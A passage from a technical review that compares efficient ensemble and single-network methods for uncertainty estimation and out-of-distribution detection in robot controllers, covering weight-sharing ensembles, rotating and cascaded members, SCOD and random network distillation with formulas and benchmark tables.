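| | Thuy and Benoit | Zamyatin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | LeNet-5, 80,865 parameters | ResNet-18, 11.17 million parameters |
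| Members | 8, with a further test of 4 | 4 |
| OOD images | New parts in the same synthetic style | House numbers |
| Starting values of the scaling vectors | Random signs | Gaussian, mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 |
| Training | 300 passes through the data, with tuned settings | 75 passes, mostly with default settings |
| Diversity measures | Mutual information, and how often a member's label differs from the ensemble's | Mutual information, and how often two members' labels differ (digits only) |

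The diversity measures are too similar to explain the conflict. The number of members does not explain it either, since Thuy and Benoit's BatchEnsemble also performed comparably to a deep ensemble with four members.

Wen and colleagues had reported better results with wider and deeper networks that trained for longer, and Zamyatin and colleagues consider network size and training time as possible reasons. But size cannot explain the success on industrial parts, where the network was 138 times smaller than the ResNet-18. The digit network, with about 53,000 weights, was about the same size as LeNet-5, and its members still agreed. The type of OOD image may matter, although the digit network's members agreed on both corrupted and unrelated images.

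The starting values are a more plausible cause. With the Gaussian values, only about 2.3% of the scaling factors start negative, and two members' weight matrices have an expected cosine similarity of

$$\frac{1}{(1 + 0.5^2)^2} = 0.64.$$

With random signs, half the factors are negative and the expected similarity is zero. Signs matter especially with ReLU activations because, if biases are ignored, a unit with an output factor of −1 is active for exactly the inputs where the same unit with a factor of +1 outputs zero. A positive factor only scales the unit's response. Thuy and Benoit chose random signs because BatchEnsemble's inventors had found that such signs often produce more diverse members.

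Longer training and a separately tuned learning rate for the scaling vectors may also have helped. Neither study tested the other's starting values, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. An engineer using BatchEnsemble should start with random signs, then check that the members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs.

The time savings also differed, though both studies used the same GPU model, an Nvidia RTX A5000. With eight LeNet-5 members, one pass through the training data took about 1.2 times as long as for a single network, and evaluation took about 1.5 times as long. With four ResNet-18 members, training took four times as long as for a single network, almost as long as for the deep ensemble. This is probably because a single LeNet-5, unlike a single ResNet-18, leaves most of the GPU idle.

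### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout creates all its members from one network, normally trained with dropout on. It therefore needs about as much training compute and storage as a single network, but ten members still require ten full forward passes unless only the last layers use dropout, in which case the earlier layers can run once.

Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori (2024), in *Tiny Deep Ensemble*, put the number of passes at around 100 and cite a six-layer network that used 94. Using fewer passes makes the score noisier, for the same reason that using fewer ensemble members does.

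A linear example shows that dropout's spread can measure something quite different from disagreement between trained members. Suppose dropout switches off each input with probability $p$ and divides the remaining inputs by $1-p$ to keep the average output unchanged. The variance of the output is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k w_k^2 x_k^2.$$

It depends on the sizes of the weights and inputs, not on whether the training data determined those weights. In the earlier motor example, the only training input was a speed of 1 with no load, and its label was 2. With $p = 0.1$, training sets the speed weight to 1.8 and leaves the load weight at its starting value, here 0.5:

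| Input (speed, load) | Standard deviation with dropout | Disagreement in a plain ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | None |
| (1, 1) | 0.62 | Depends on the random load weights |
| (100, 0) | 60 | None |

Dropout predictions spread very little for the load, which the data never covered, but widely for the high speed. The hidden layers in a deep network change this pattern, but the spread still depends partly on the dropout rate the engineer chose.

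The image results are mixed. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, four dropout passes detected house numbers no better than a single network. But Zamyatin and colleagues trained that network without dropout and used dropout only in testing, which may have hurt the dropout results.

Dropout causes another problem in very small networks, because switching off units removes capacity they need. In Ghanathe and Wilton's experiments, it lowered a small digit classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.910 to 0.886. With dropout, the classifier's AUROC for detecting images of clothing was 0.48, about chance, compared with 0.78 for two separately trained networks.

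### Several small networks inside one

A MIMO network takes M inputs at once and has M outputs. It is trained and used as follows:

1. During training, each of the M inputs is a different random example, and each output learns to predict the label of its own input.
2. Because the inputs are unrelated, the network learns to keep them apart, and separate subnetworks form within the shared hidden layers.
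3. During operation, the controller feeds the same input into all M places and receives M predictions from one forward pass.

Only the first and last layers of a MIMO network need to be larger than those of a single network, so it takes little more compute to run. In Thuy and Benoit's study, a MIMO network with three members took about 15% longer to evaluate than a single network. Training took 1.5 times as long because it needed 50% more passes through the data.

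MIMO's subnetworks must fit in the capacity of one network, which usually limits it to three or four members. With LeNet-5, MIMO's accuracy on the familiar parts was 96.63%, compared with 97.72% for the single network. Its mutual information rose only slightly on the new parts.

Even so, MIMO rejected new parts about as well as the deep ensemble when the score was total uncertainty, because each member was less certain about them. This fits the earlier image results, but it is less useful for a controller whose networks output only point predictions. With only three members, a disagreement score would also be very noisy.

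Packed-Ensembles, which Laurent and colleagues proposed in 2022, fix in advance how the network is divided among the members. Each member is a narrower network with its own weights, and grouped layers run the members side by side in one pass. For example, an engineer could double the width of the 512 by 512 layer to 1,024 and split it into four groups of 256. Each group has $256^2 = 65{,}536$ weights, so the four together have 262,144, the same number as the original layer.

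The amount of arithmetic in that layer is also unchanged, though latency depends on how efficiently the hardware runs grouped layers. Each member is half as wide as the original network and may be less accurate. Kirsch found that narrower networks disagreed more on handwritten digits, so making members narrower does not necessarily make them agree more.

Engineers can use the software library described in *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) to compare these designs on their own data. It includes BatchEnsemble, MIMO, Packed-Ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and plain deep ensembles, and can combine some of them, for example into an ensemble of dropout networks. It measures efficiency by counting parameters and arithmetic operations, so an engineer would still have to time the chosen design on the robot's own computer.

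### Members that differ only in their normalization layers

Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale intermediate values to stabilise training. Such a layer turns a value $y$ into

$$\bar y = \gamma\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In Tiny Deep Ensemble, each member has its own normalization layers, and the members share everything else. In the ResNet-32 that Ahmed and colleagues examined, parameters other than the weights and biases made up only about 1% of the total.

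Engineers can train all the members at once or derive them from one trained network. To derive each new member, they freeze the network's weights except in the normalization layers, which they reset and retrain.

Ahmed and colleagues report that the ensemble has the same latency as a single network when its members run in parallel, and that BatchEnsemble has up to twice that latency. They do not name the device. After the first normalization layer, the members' intermediate values differ, so every later layer must process M inputs instead of one. The latency can match a single network's only if the hardware has enough idle capacity, and the extra arithmetic still uses energy. On hardware that cannot process batches, the ensemble needs M sequential passes.

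The evidence for its uncertainty estimates is also weaker than it first appears. For all five network designs tested, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 0.03 and 0.38 percentage points lower with five members than with one. A deep ensemble usually improves accuracy, so the lack of a gain may mean the members make similar predictions.

For OOD detection, Ahmed and colleagues measured how much average entropy rose on unfamiliar images relative to its value on familiar ones. The rise was larger for their method than for a deep ensemble, dropout or BatchEnsemble. But a relative rise can be large because the starting value is small. An increase from 0.01 to 0.10 is tenfold, while the larger increase from 0.10 to 0.50 is only fivefold. The relative rise also doesn't show how much the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, which AUROC measures.

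Ahmed and colleagues' regression tests are closer to the problems that controllers face. On ten standard datasets, their five-member ensemble matched or beat a deep ensemble's average prediction error on eight, but had a worse negative log-likelihood, which also penalises wrong estimates of uncertainty, on all ten. On Kin8nm, a dataset about the motion of a simulated robot arm, its error was 0.07 and the deep ensemble's was 0.09, but its negative log-likelihood was 0.95 compared with −1.20. The deep ensemble therefore gave the correct values a probability density about 8.6 times as high on average (geometric mean). Ahmed and colleagues attribute such gaps to training for low error instead of good likelihood, so different training might narrow them.

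A snapshot ensemble also takes its members from one training run by saving copies of the network at different points. This reduces only the computation needed for training, because the controller must still store and run every copy. Thuy and Benoit found that most of the snapshots disagreed too little on new parts, much as Fort and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10.

### Members that share the early layers

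In a last-layer ensemble, the network processes the input once up to a late layer, and several separate output heads each turn the result into a prediction. This saves computation on any hardware because the members share intermediate results.

The saving in storage depends on where the split is. Ahmed and colleagues describe a design that repeats the last two convolutional layers and the classifier. In ResNet-32 these hold about 75% of the parameters, so five members would need

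$$0.25 + 5 \times 0.75 = 4$$

times the storage of one network, compared with five for a plain ensemble.

Repeating only the final linear layer takes much less computation, but it can remove the disagreement entirely. If the shared layers are frozen, each ending is a linear model of their outputs, called features. Suppose there are 512 features and thousands of training examples whose feature vectors span all 512 dimensions. The squared-error loss then has a single best set of weights, and every member converges to it from any random start. The earlier formula gives zero disagreement for every input, because no part of a new feature vector can lie outside the span of the training features. The endings therefore need hidden layers of their own, different training data, or fixed random functions like those of Osband and colleagues.

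An early-exit ensemble attaches classifiers at several depths in one network and treats them as the ensemble's members. The early classifiers receive less processed features and need extra layers to be accurate. In one of Ghanathe and Wilton's networks, those layers added 397,000 parameters.

Their own design, QUTE, uses early exits only for training:

1. They attach several small output blocks to the end of the network, and an early exit at a different depth for each block.
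2. Before each batch of training data, they copy the weights of a layer in each early exit into the matching output block.
3. They train everything together, then freeze the main network for the last 10% of training.
4. They delete the early exits, and the controller averages the predictions of the output blocks.

The output blocks in the same network add only 8,200 parameters. Ghanathe and Wilton compared how well the methods detect OOD inputs, and measured program size and latency on two microcontrollers:

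| Method | Digits: AUROC | Digits: size | Digits: latency | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: size | CIFAR-10: latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.07 | 100.3 KB | 5.0 ms | 0.88 | 344.4 KB | 58.0 ms |
| Early-exit ensemble | 0.85 | 113.5 KB | 23.7 ms | 0.90 | 735.5 KB | 65.4 ms |
| QUTE | 0.84 | 108.2 KB | 5.8 ms | 0.91 | 355.3 KB | 59.6 ms |
| Deep ensemble of two | 0.78 | 109.3 KB | 9.3 ms | 0.92 | 423.4 KB | 116.2 ms |

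(The digit networks ran on the smaller chip and the CIFAR-10 networks on the larger one. The OOD images were clothing and house numbers. The AUROC counts only familiar images that the network classified correctly.)

On CIFAR-10, QUTE nearly matched the AUROC of two separate networks with about half the latency. On digits, the single network had an AUROC of 0.07, so its score nearly always ranked clothing as more familiar than digits. Each of the ensembles corrected most of this error. The early-exit ensemble was slower on digits than two complete networks, so a single forward pass does not guarantee low latency.

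Hydra has the same output blocks but trains each one to imitate one member of a full ensemble. Its AUROC on digits was 0.71, so the imitation seems to matter.

Ghanathe and Wilton also tested whether a drop in confidence could be used to detect a drop in accuracy under fog, noise and similar corruptions. QUTE equalled or beat the other methods, but the monitor averaged confidence over 100 predictions. At 20 predictions a second, that takes five seconds, so the monitor is better suited to gradual changes, such as a lens getting dirty, than to a sudden obstacle.

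QUTE has limits on larger networks. It cannot have more members than the network's depth, and too many members impair the training of the shared layers. Ghanathe and Wilton advise considering specialised OOD detectors for large models.

### GroupEnsemble

GroupEnsemble (Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives its members from one trained object detector. The detector has an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a decoder, which searches those features using a set of learned vectors called object queries. An existing method, Group DETR, speeds up training by using several sets of queries at once, then discards all but one set. GroupEnsemble keeps all the sets, five by default, and uses each one as an ensemble member.

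The decoder processes the five sets in parallel without letting them exchange information, so each produces a complete list of objects. The program then groups overlapping boxes that have the same label. If $n$ boxes with confidences $c_i$ form a group and there are $G$ sets of queries, the group's confidence is

$$c = \frac{\min(n, G)}{G}\,\max_i c_i.$$

If only two of the five sets find a pedestrian, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.36. The spread of the boxes measures uncertainty about the pedestrian's position.

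Yang and colleagues trained the detectors on street scenes and tested them on similar scenes and on versions with simulated fog. Their main measure, probabilistic detection quality (PDQ), rewards accurate detections with well-judged uncertainty about label and position:

| Method | PDQ, clear | PDQ, fog | Calibration error, fog | Parameters (millions) | Decoder latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
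| Single detector | 9.4 | 9.5 | 17.1 | 43.17 | 10.7 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 18.9 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 43.17 | 18.4 ms |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.8 | 17.2 | 14.4 | 43.48 | 18.4 ms |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 21.4 | 19.1 | 14.0 | 43.48 | 18.4 ms |
| Five separate decoders | 19.3 | 17.5 | 12.1 | 89.27 | 53.4 ms |

GroupEnsemble scored almost as high as the separate decoders on PDQ, and it scored higher than them when dropout was added. The separate decoders had the lowest calibration error. Much of the gain over the single detector arises because that detector doesn't estimate its uncertainty about position.

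The latency comparison favours the designs that share a decoder, because the five separate decoders ran in sequence and the others ran in parallel. Each additional set of queries takes only about 2 milliseconds, and nine sets take 26.6 milliseconds in total. Five sets would leave 31.6 milliseconds of the earlier 50-millisecond control period for the encoder and everything else.

PDQ does not measure OOD detection. The foggy scenes contain the same kinds of objects as the training images, and the experiment did not test whether uncertainty could separate foggy scenes from clear ones. If all five sets of queries miss an unknown object, there are no boxes to compare, and the controller receives no warning.

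### Tests on control tasks

Among ensembles that share weights, Monte Carlo dropout has the most direct evidence from control tasks. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro found that it was worse than a deep ensemble at detecting altered physics on Cartpole but better on Pendulum. Kahn et al. and Lütjens et al. used dropout in closed loop, but always with five or more networks trained on resampled data, so their results do not show what dropout contributes by itself.

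The closest closed-loop test of a last-layer ensemble used UNISafe, a safety filter by Seo and colleagues whose small networks all receive the output of one shared image encoder. UNISafe reduced failures, but it missed the delay in Cao and Bansal's example of late camera images, where its score stayed below the threshold. Separate networks given the same images would probably have missed the delay too.

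None of the studies of BatchEnsemble, MIMO, Tiny Deep Ensemble, QUTE and GroupEnsemble discussed here connected the method to a controller. The savings from these methods would matter most in perception, where five copies of an image network may not run within one control period. Ten complete copies of a small dynamics model like Klein's can run in time, so an engineer could keep the members separate and avoid the risk that shared weights make their predictions agree.

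## Comparisons with ensembles that run fewer members per input

A controller can save computation while keeping an ensemble's members fully separate by not running all of them in full on every input. It can rotate through the members on successive video frames, which usually show almost the same scene, or stop early when the first results are clear. Neither approach saves storage, because the controller may have to run any member next.

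### Taking turns on video frames

Meding, Bodin and colleagues (2023), in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, proposed Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time, in which each video frame goes to a single member. The prediction for a sequence of $T$ frames is the average

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{\sigma(t)}(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is frame $t$ and $\sigma(t)$ is the member whose turn it is. Five members need only one forward pass per frame between them. That is 20% of the computation of a full ensemble, as Bodin and Meding note in *Predictive Performance and Calibration of Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time* (2023), the master's thesis behind the method. The members train on single images, so training requires no video.

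The test data were traffic signs filmed from cars, with 11 cropped images of each sign taken at 15 images a second. The OOD signs, such as destination signs, belonged to none of the training classes.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy, rare signs | Calibration error (points) | OOD detection accuracy | The same with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, one frame | 94.85% | 87.42% | 0.21 | – | – |
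| Single network, 11 frames | 97.34% | 87.70% | 2.88 | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 11 frames | 97.10% | 85.52% | 4.03 | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| Five members taking turns | 97.60% | 89.53% | 2.25 | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Five members on every frame | 97.64% | 89.41% | 2.25 | 91.9% | 92.0% |

Having the members take turns matched the full ensemble on every measure. Most of the gain in overall accuracy came from averaging over frames, which cut the error from 5.15% to 2.66% with a single network. Using five members cut it further to 2.40%. The extra members helped more on rare signs, although that test had only 625 sequences. Averaging over frames worsened calibration, probably because it lowers confidence and the researchers had adjusted confidence on single frames.

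With temperature scaling, the single network detected OOD inputs almost as well as the ensembles. The score was the entropy of the averaged prediction, so the experiment did not test disagreement between members. Meding and colleagues also fitted each alarm threshold on a sample that included OOD signs, which engineers may not have before deployment.

### Sudden events and moving scenes

With five members at 20 frames a second, the combined outputs span 200 milliseconds from first to last. Suppose an obstacle appears suddenly. Every member correctly gives it a probability of 95%, having given 5% before, and the controller averages the last five outputs:

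| Frames that show the obstacle | Averaged probability | Variance of the five outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 59% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 77% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 95% | 0 |

A full ensemble would output 95% on the first frame. With one member run per frame, the average passes 50% only on the third frame, 100 milliseconds later, when a car at 20 metres a second has travelled another 2 metres. The variance also rises as if the members disagreed, although they would all give the same output on any one frame. For an unfamiliar object, the disagreement score is complete only after all five members have processed a frame containing it.

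Steady motion causes the same confusion. If the car approaches a wall at that speed, the distance falls by 1 metre per frame, so five perfect distance estimates, one per frame, have a standard deviation of 1.4 metres. The traffic-sign test avoids this problem because a sign's class doesn't change as the car approaches. For three-dimensional object detection, Meding and colleagues suggest combining the outputs with a Kalman filter, which predicts how an object moves between frames.

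Running one ensemble member per frame, in rotation, suits a fixed control period because every frame needs exactly one forward pass. The experiments used recorded images, so they do not show whether a controller could tolerate the delay that rotation introduces.

### Correcting for the camera's movement

UfM\* (Uncertainty from Motion), the method that Sudhakar and colleagues developed for depth estimation, can also have its members take turns, but it corrects for the camera's movement before comparing them. For each new image, it works as follows:

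1. One member predicts the distance to every point in the image.
2. The program groups neighbouring pixels into three-dimensional blobs, each a Gaussian with a centre $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$.
3. It uses the camera's known movement to calculate where the blobs from earlier images should now appear.
4. It matches old and new blobs that overlap in the image and measures how far apart they are in space.
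5. It keeps a running average of these distances and turns it into an uncertainty for each pixel.

The distance is

$$W^2 = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right).$$

The second term is zero when the blobs have the same shape. In that case, if one member places a chair 2.0 metres away and the next places it 2.3 metres away after the correction, $W^2$ is 0.09 square metres. In the wall example, five perfect predictions would all put the wall in the same place, so the score would be zero.

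Sudhakar and colleagues trained their networks on one set of indoor scenes and tested them on 100 videos from another. The calibration error here compares the stated and actual chances that the true depth is within 25% of the prediction:

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Energy for uncertainty | Memory for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 1.33 | 0.17 | 1,857 mJ | 1,245 MB |
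| UfM\*, ten members taking turns | 0.96 | 0.12 | 66 mJ | 1,245 MB |
| One network with learned variance | 4.10 | 0.24 | 10 mJ | 0.01 MB |
| UfM\*, one network | 1.11 | 0.13 | 61 mJ | 0.04 MB |

(Smoothing the uncertainty map over time takes another 0.2 MB in both versions of UfM\*.)

UfM\* gave better uncertainty estimates than the full ensemble while using about 4% of the energy, but the version with ten members saved no memory. The version with one network, which compares that network's predictions from different viewpoints, did nearly as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from the extra views rather than the extra members.

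On the Jetson AGX Orin, UfM\* added 2 milliseconds of GPU time and 24 milliseconds of CPU time to each prediction, while the full ensemble added 252 milliseconds. The large depth network itself takes 27 milliseconds, so the total is 53 milliseconds if the steps run in sequence, just over a 50-millisecond control period. With the compact FastDepth network, the total is 37 milliseconds.

The method assumes a static scene. A walking pedestrian changes position between views, so the score can rise even when every depth prediction is correct. When a pedestrian has just stepped out from behind a van, the camera has seen that region only once, so there is no second view to compare and only the network's learned variance can give a warning.

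The running average can also delay a warning, because each new distance counts only in proportion to its share of all the views so far. If every view has equal weight and the camera has watched a region for 90 images, or three seconds at 30 images a second, the next measurement has a weight of 1 in 91.

The most serious failure for OOD detection occurred when Sudhakar and colleagues tested the networks trained on indoor scenes with images of forests, roads and cities. Accuracy was close to zero, but the uncertainty stayed comparatively low with both the ensemble and UfM\*. Disagreement between predictions cannot exceed their range. If the true distance is 50 metres and the predictions are all far from it but within a metre of each other, the uncertainty score is still low.

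UfM\* has run at 30 images a second on a real robot, a miniature car with a Raspberry Pi 5 computer. This version used one network, and Sudhakar and colleagues do not report that the car changed its driving in response to the score. If a car did stop after an alarm, a single network would keep receiving the same image and predicting the same depths, so the running average would fall and the car might set off again although nothing had improved. If separate members took turns, their predicted depths could continue to differ while the car stood still, which may be a reason to keep more than one member.

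### Running more members only near the threshold

A cascade runs one member first and uses the others only if the result is unclear. The usual rule is to stop only when the first member is confident. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that this wastes computation when the aim is to decide whether to raise an alarm. If the first member's score is far above or far below the alarm threshold, a second member is unlikely to change the decision.

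Their cascade therefore runs another member only when the score falls in a window around the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the window runs from 0.40 to 0.60. A first score of 0.15 means no alarm, and 0.90 means an alarm. A score of 0.55 makes the cascade run the second member. If that member gives 0.35, the average is 0.45 and there is no alarm.

Xia and Bouganis tested ensembles of two on ImageNet, with windows that normally sent 20% of familiar images to the second member. In one test, the classifier could reject its least certain predictions until only 5% of those it accepted were wrong. The table shows the share it accepted and the average latency on a server processor, using ResNet-50 networks:

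| Method | Predictions accepted | Average latency |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 54.2% | 39.7 ms |
| Cascade of two | 57.0% | 50.6 ms |
| Full ensemble of two | 57.5% | 84.2 ms |
| Packed-Ensemble of four | 53.7% | 67.6 ms |

The cascade achieved 85% of the ensemble's gain while adding about a quarter as much latency. A cascade of two EfficientNet-B2 networks also accepted about as many predictions as one EfficientNet-B4, a larger network of the same family, with less than 30% of the arithmetic.

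Larger single networks were not reliably better than smaller ones at detecting unknown classes, and some were worse. Adding a second ensemble member reliably reduced the share of OOD images mistaken for known classes. This gives ensembles an advantage in detecting unknown classes, although Abe and colleagues had found that one larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy on known classes.

The cascade has a weakness for monitors that rely on disagreement between members, because the first decision depends on a single member's own uncertainty. If that member is confidently wrong, the cascade stops without running the others, whose disagreement could have revealed the error. In Xia and Bouganis's earlier work, disagreement was the best score on such images. A plain regression network gives no measure of its own uncertainty, so it could not make the first decision.

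### Average and worst-case computation in a cascade

If a share $q$ of inputs goes on to all M members, the average number of forward passes per input is

$$1 + (M-1)q.$$

If a five-member cascade sends 10% of inputs on to the other four members, it averages 1.4 passes per input, but the worst case is still five. For the object detector whose decoder takes 10.7 milliseconds, the average is 15 milliseconds and the worst case is about 53.5. With a 50-millisecond control period, every input that needs all five decoders would miss its deadline, which at 20 images a second would happen twice a second on average. The cascade would save energy and free the processor for other work most of the time, but the engineer would still have to plan for five passes.

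Unfamiliar surroundings also raise the average number of passes per image. In one of Xia and Bouganis's tests, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, 15% of familiar images went on to the second member. In an equal mixture of familiar and OOD images, about half did, which implies about 85% of the OOD images. If a five-member cascade ran its other four members on 85% of images, it would average 4.4 passes per image, so the robot's computer would process images more slowly when the robot entered unfamiliar conditions.

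Xia and Bouganis restored most of the savings in computation by resetting the window from the scores of the mixed images. Resetting needs no labels, so a robot could do it during operation. But the robot would first have to collect enough scores, so resetting would not help in the first moments after a sudden change.

With the object detector, treating every late score as an alarm would trigger the fallback controller about twice a second, even in familiar conditions. Xia and Bouganis tested on separate images, without a controller, so they did not measure how a cascade affects safety.

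### Stopping when early exits agree

Instead of leaving some members out, SQUAD stops all of them partway. Gambella, Pittorino and colleagues (2026), in *SQUAD*, run three separate networks in parallel, each with classifiers at three depths, called exits:

1. At each exit, the networks vote for a class in order of how much computation they need, cheapest first.
2. Once two networks agree, a statistical test checks that both are confident.
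3. If the test succeeds, all three networks stop. Otherwise they continue to the next exit.
4. At the last exit, the system gives an answer even if the networks have not agreed.

The test calculates a lower bound on the average confidence. For two votes with confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$, the bound is

$$\frac{c_1+c_2}{2} - 6.31\,\frac{|c_1-c_2|}{2}.$$

The factor is large because spread is hard to estimate from two values. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble stopped running members once the bound exceeded 0.95. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.97 give a bound of 0.917, so another member runs, while 0.99 and 0.985 give 0.972, so the ensemble stops.

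On CIFAR-10, SQUAD reduced the arithmetic on the path that determines latency by 70% compared with a conventional ensemble of three networks from a different design search, but accuracy fell from 97.64% to 96.97%. The savings shrank to 56% and 42% on two harder datasets because more images had to go deeper into the networks. SQUAD's total arithmetic was still nearly three times that of a single network with early exits. On a microcontroller, which runs the members in sequence, latency would depend on this total.

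Inputs on which the networks do not confidently agree take the most computation and get the least reliable answers. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error was 0.6 percentage points at the first exit and 13.7 at the last. A control period would have to be long enough for all three networks to run to the end. An engineer could treat a lack of agreement at the last exit as an alarm, but Gambella and colleagues did not test this. They counted operations but did not time them on hardware, and their experiments included no OOD images or closed-loop trials.

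## Comparisons with single-network detectors

Running fewer members per input saves computation, but engineers still have to train and store every member. Other detectors work with a single task network, the one that makes the controller's predictions. They compute an OOD score from its gradients, features or outputs, or from a separate network trained for the purpose. (DEEDEE, which scores recent readings with simple statistics, needs no network at all.)

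| Method | What the score measures | Added work per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| SCOD | How far the output could move under weight changes that the training data allow | One backward pass per output |
| Random network distillation (RND) | One network's error in imitating another, random network | Two forward passes, possibly of small networks |
| Contextual similarity distillation (CSD) | A learned estimate of an ensemble's variance | A forward pass of one more model |
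| SNGP and DDU | Distance or density among the network's features | A small matrix calculation |
| Evidential networks | The amount of evidence that the network outputs | Almost none |

### Weight changes that the training data allow

Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021) proposed SCOD in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*. It estimates how far a trained network's output at a new input could move under weight changes that barely affect its predictions on the training data.

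For a network with one numerical output, let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A backward pass computes it. With $n$ training examples, the curvature matrix (called the Fisher information matrix) is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g(x_i)\,g(x_i)^{\mathsf T}.$$

Its eigenvectors $u_j$ with the largest eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ are the directions in which a weight change disturbs the training predictions most. The score is

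$$s(x) = \varepsilon^2\left[\lVert g(x)\rVert^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + 1/(2n\varepsilon^2)}\,\big(u_j \cdot g(x)\big)^2\right],$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how widely the weights could vary before training and $k$ is the number of eigenvectors kept. The first term measures the output's total sensitivity to the weights, and the sum subtracts the part that the training data determine.

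In the motor example, the gradient is the input. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and the single training input (1, 0), SCOD's score is 0.33 at (1, 0), 1.33 at (1, 1) and 3,333 at (100, 0). Unlike an ordinary ensemble, SCOD gives a warning at (100, 0), because its formula, like the Bayesian prediction, allows for noise in the training label.

A network with 11 million weights would have a curvature matrix with over 100 trillion entries, so SCOD never builds it:

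1. For each training example, it runs one forward pass and one backward pass per output.
2. It multiplies the gradients by random matrices and adds the results to a running total called a sketch, whose size doesn't depend on the number of examples.
3. It extracts the top $k$ eigenvectors from the sketch.
4. During operation, it computes the gradient at each new input and applies the formula.

Leaving out the smaller eigenvectors can only raise the score, so this approximation errs on the side of caution.

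Sharma and colleagues compared SCOD with ensembles of five on a desktop GPU. The table shows a version that uses only the last layers of the network, which was usually the best:

| Task | AUROC, ensemble | AUROC, SCOD | Time, one network | Time, ensemble | Time, SCOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.870 | 0.963 | 0.24 ms | 1.99 ms | 1.02 ms |
| Angle of a rotated digit | 0.788 | 0.952 | 0.48 ms | 3.79 ms | 1.17 ms |
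| Aircraft position on a runway | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.13 ms | 30.79 ms | 7.34 ms |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 0.982 | 0.985 | 0.49 ms | 3.26 ms | 1.19 ms |
| Digits 0 to 4 | 0.965 | 0.964 | 0.44 ms | 3.18 ms | 4.31 ms |
| Five CIFAR-10 classes | Not tested | 0.932 | 10.93 ms | Not tested | 56.68 ms |

SCOD was much better than the ensemble on the two small regression tasks and about equal on the others. The runway task closely resembles the taxiing problem of Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, but the OOD images showed clouds or later times of day. In a further test, SCOD did about as well as the ensemble at identifying images on which the network made large errors.

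The ensemble's run times are surprisingly long. On the runway task it took 14 times as long as one network, although five forward passes in sequence should take only five times as long, or about 10.7 milliseconds. A more efficient implementation would therefore remove most of the ensemble's speed disadvantage. The last-layer version of SCOD would still be about 30% faster than the ensemble, but the full version, at 18.1 milliseconds, would be slower.

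SCOD's run time also grows with the number of outputs, because each one needs its own backward pass. This made it slower than the ensemble on the digits 0 to 4, and a dynamics model that predicts 20 state variables would need 20 backward passes. Software for running networks on embedded chips often supports only forward passes, which could rule out SCOD.

Storage is a less obvious problem. Each eigenvector has one number for every weight it covers. The full version kept seven eigenvectors for the runway network, so it stored seven extra numbers per weight, compared with four for an ensemble of five networks.

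Detection performance depends on which layers the engineer includes, and this is the method's most serious weakness as a detector. On CIFAR-10, the full version had an AUROC of 0.908, lower than the 0.922 from the single network's own entropy. The final layer alone worked best for unseen CIFAR-10 classes, but detecting images of house numbers required more layers. An engineer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect has no reliable way to choose which layers to include.

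### Imitating a random network

Burda and colleagues developed random network distillation (RND) to help learning agents find new situations. It uses two networks of the same design:

1. Give the target network random weights and never train it.
2. Train the predictor network to reproduce the target's outputs on the training inputs.
3. During operation, run both networks and use the predictor's error as the score.

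If the networks have $K$ outputs, $u_i$ for the predictor and $g_i$ for the target, the score is

$$\epsilon^2(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(u_i(x) - g_i(x)\big)^2.$$

The predictor is not trained to match the target on inputs unlike its training data, so its error tends to be larger on those inputs. The method needs no labels and does not change the task network.

The result from Zanger and colleagues explains why this error resembles disagreement. Let $d_0 = u_0 - g$ be the difference between the two networks before training. For infinitely wide networks, the difference afterwards is

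$$d_\infty(x) = d_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,d_0(X),$$

where $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel. This has the same form as the random part of a trained ensemble member, with $d_0$ in place of the member's starting output. Since $d_0$ is the difference of two independent random functions, its variance is twice as large. Half the RND score, $\tfrac12\epsilon^2(x)$, therefore has exactly the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble with $K+1$ members.

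A pair of networks with four outputs each would thus match the precision of the default ensemble of five. With 512 units in the last hidden layer, 200 outputs need only about 100,000 weights in each network, but in theory they give as precise a score as an ensemble of 201 separately trained members.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- All the networks are infinitely wide, with the same architecture and the same distribution of starting weights.
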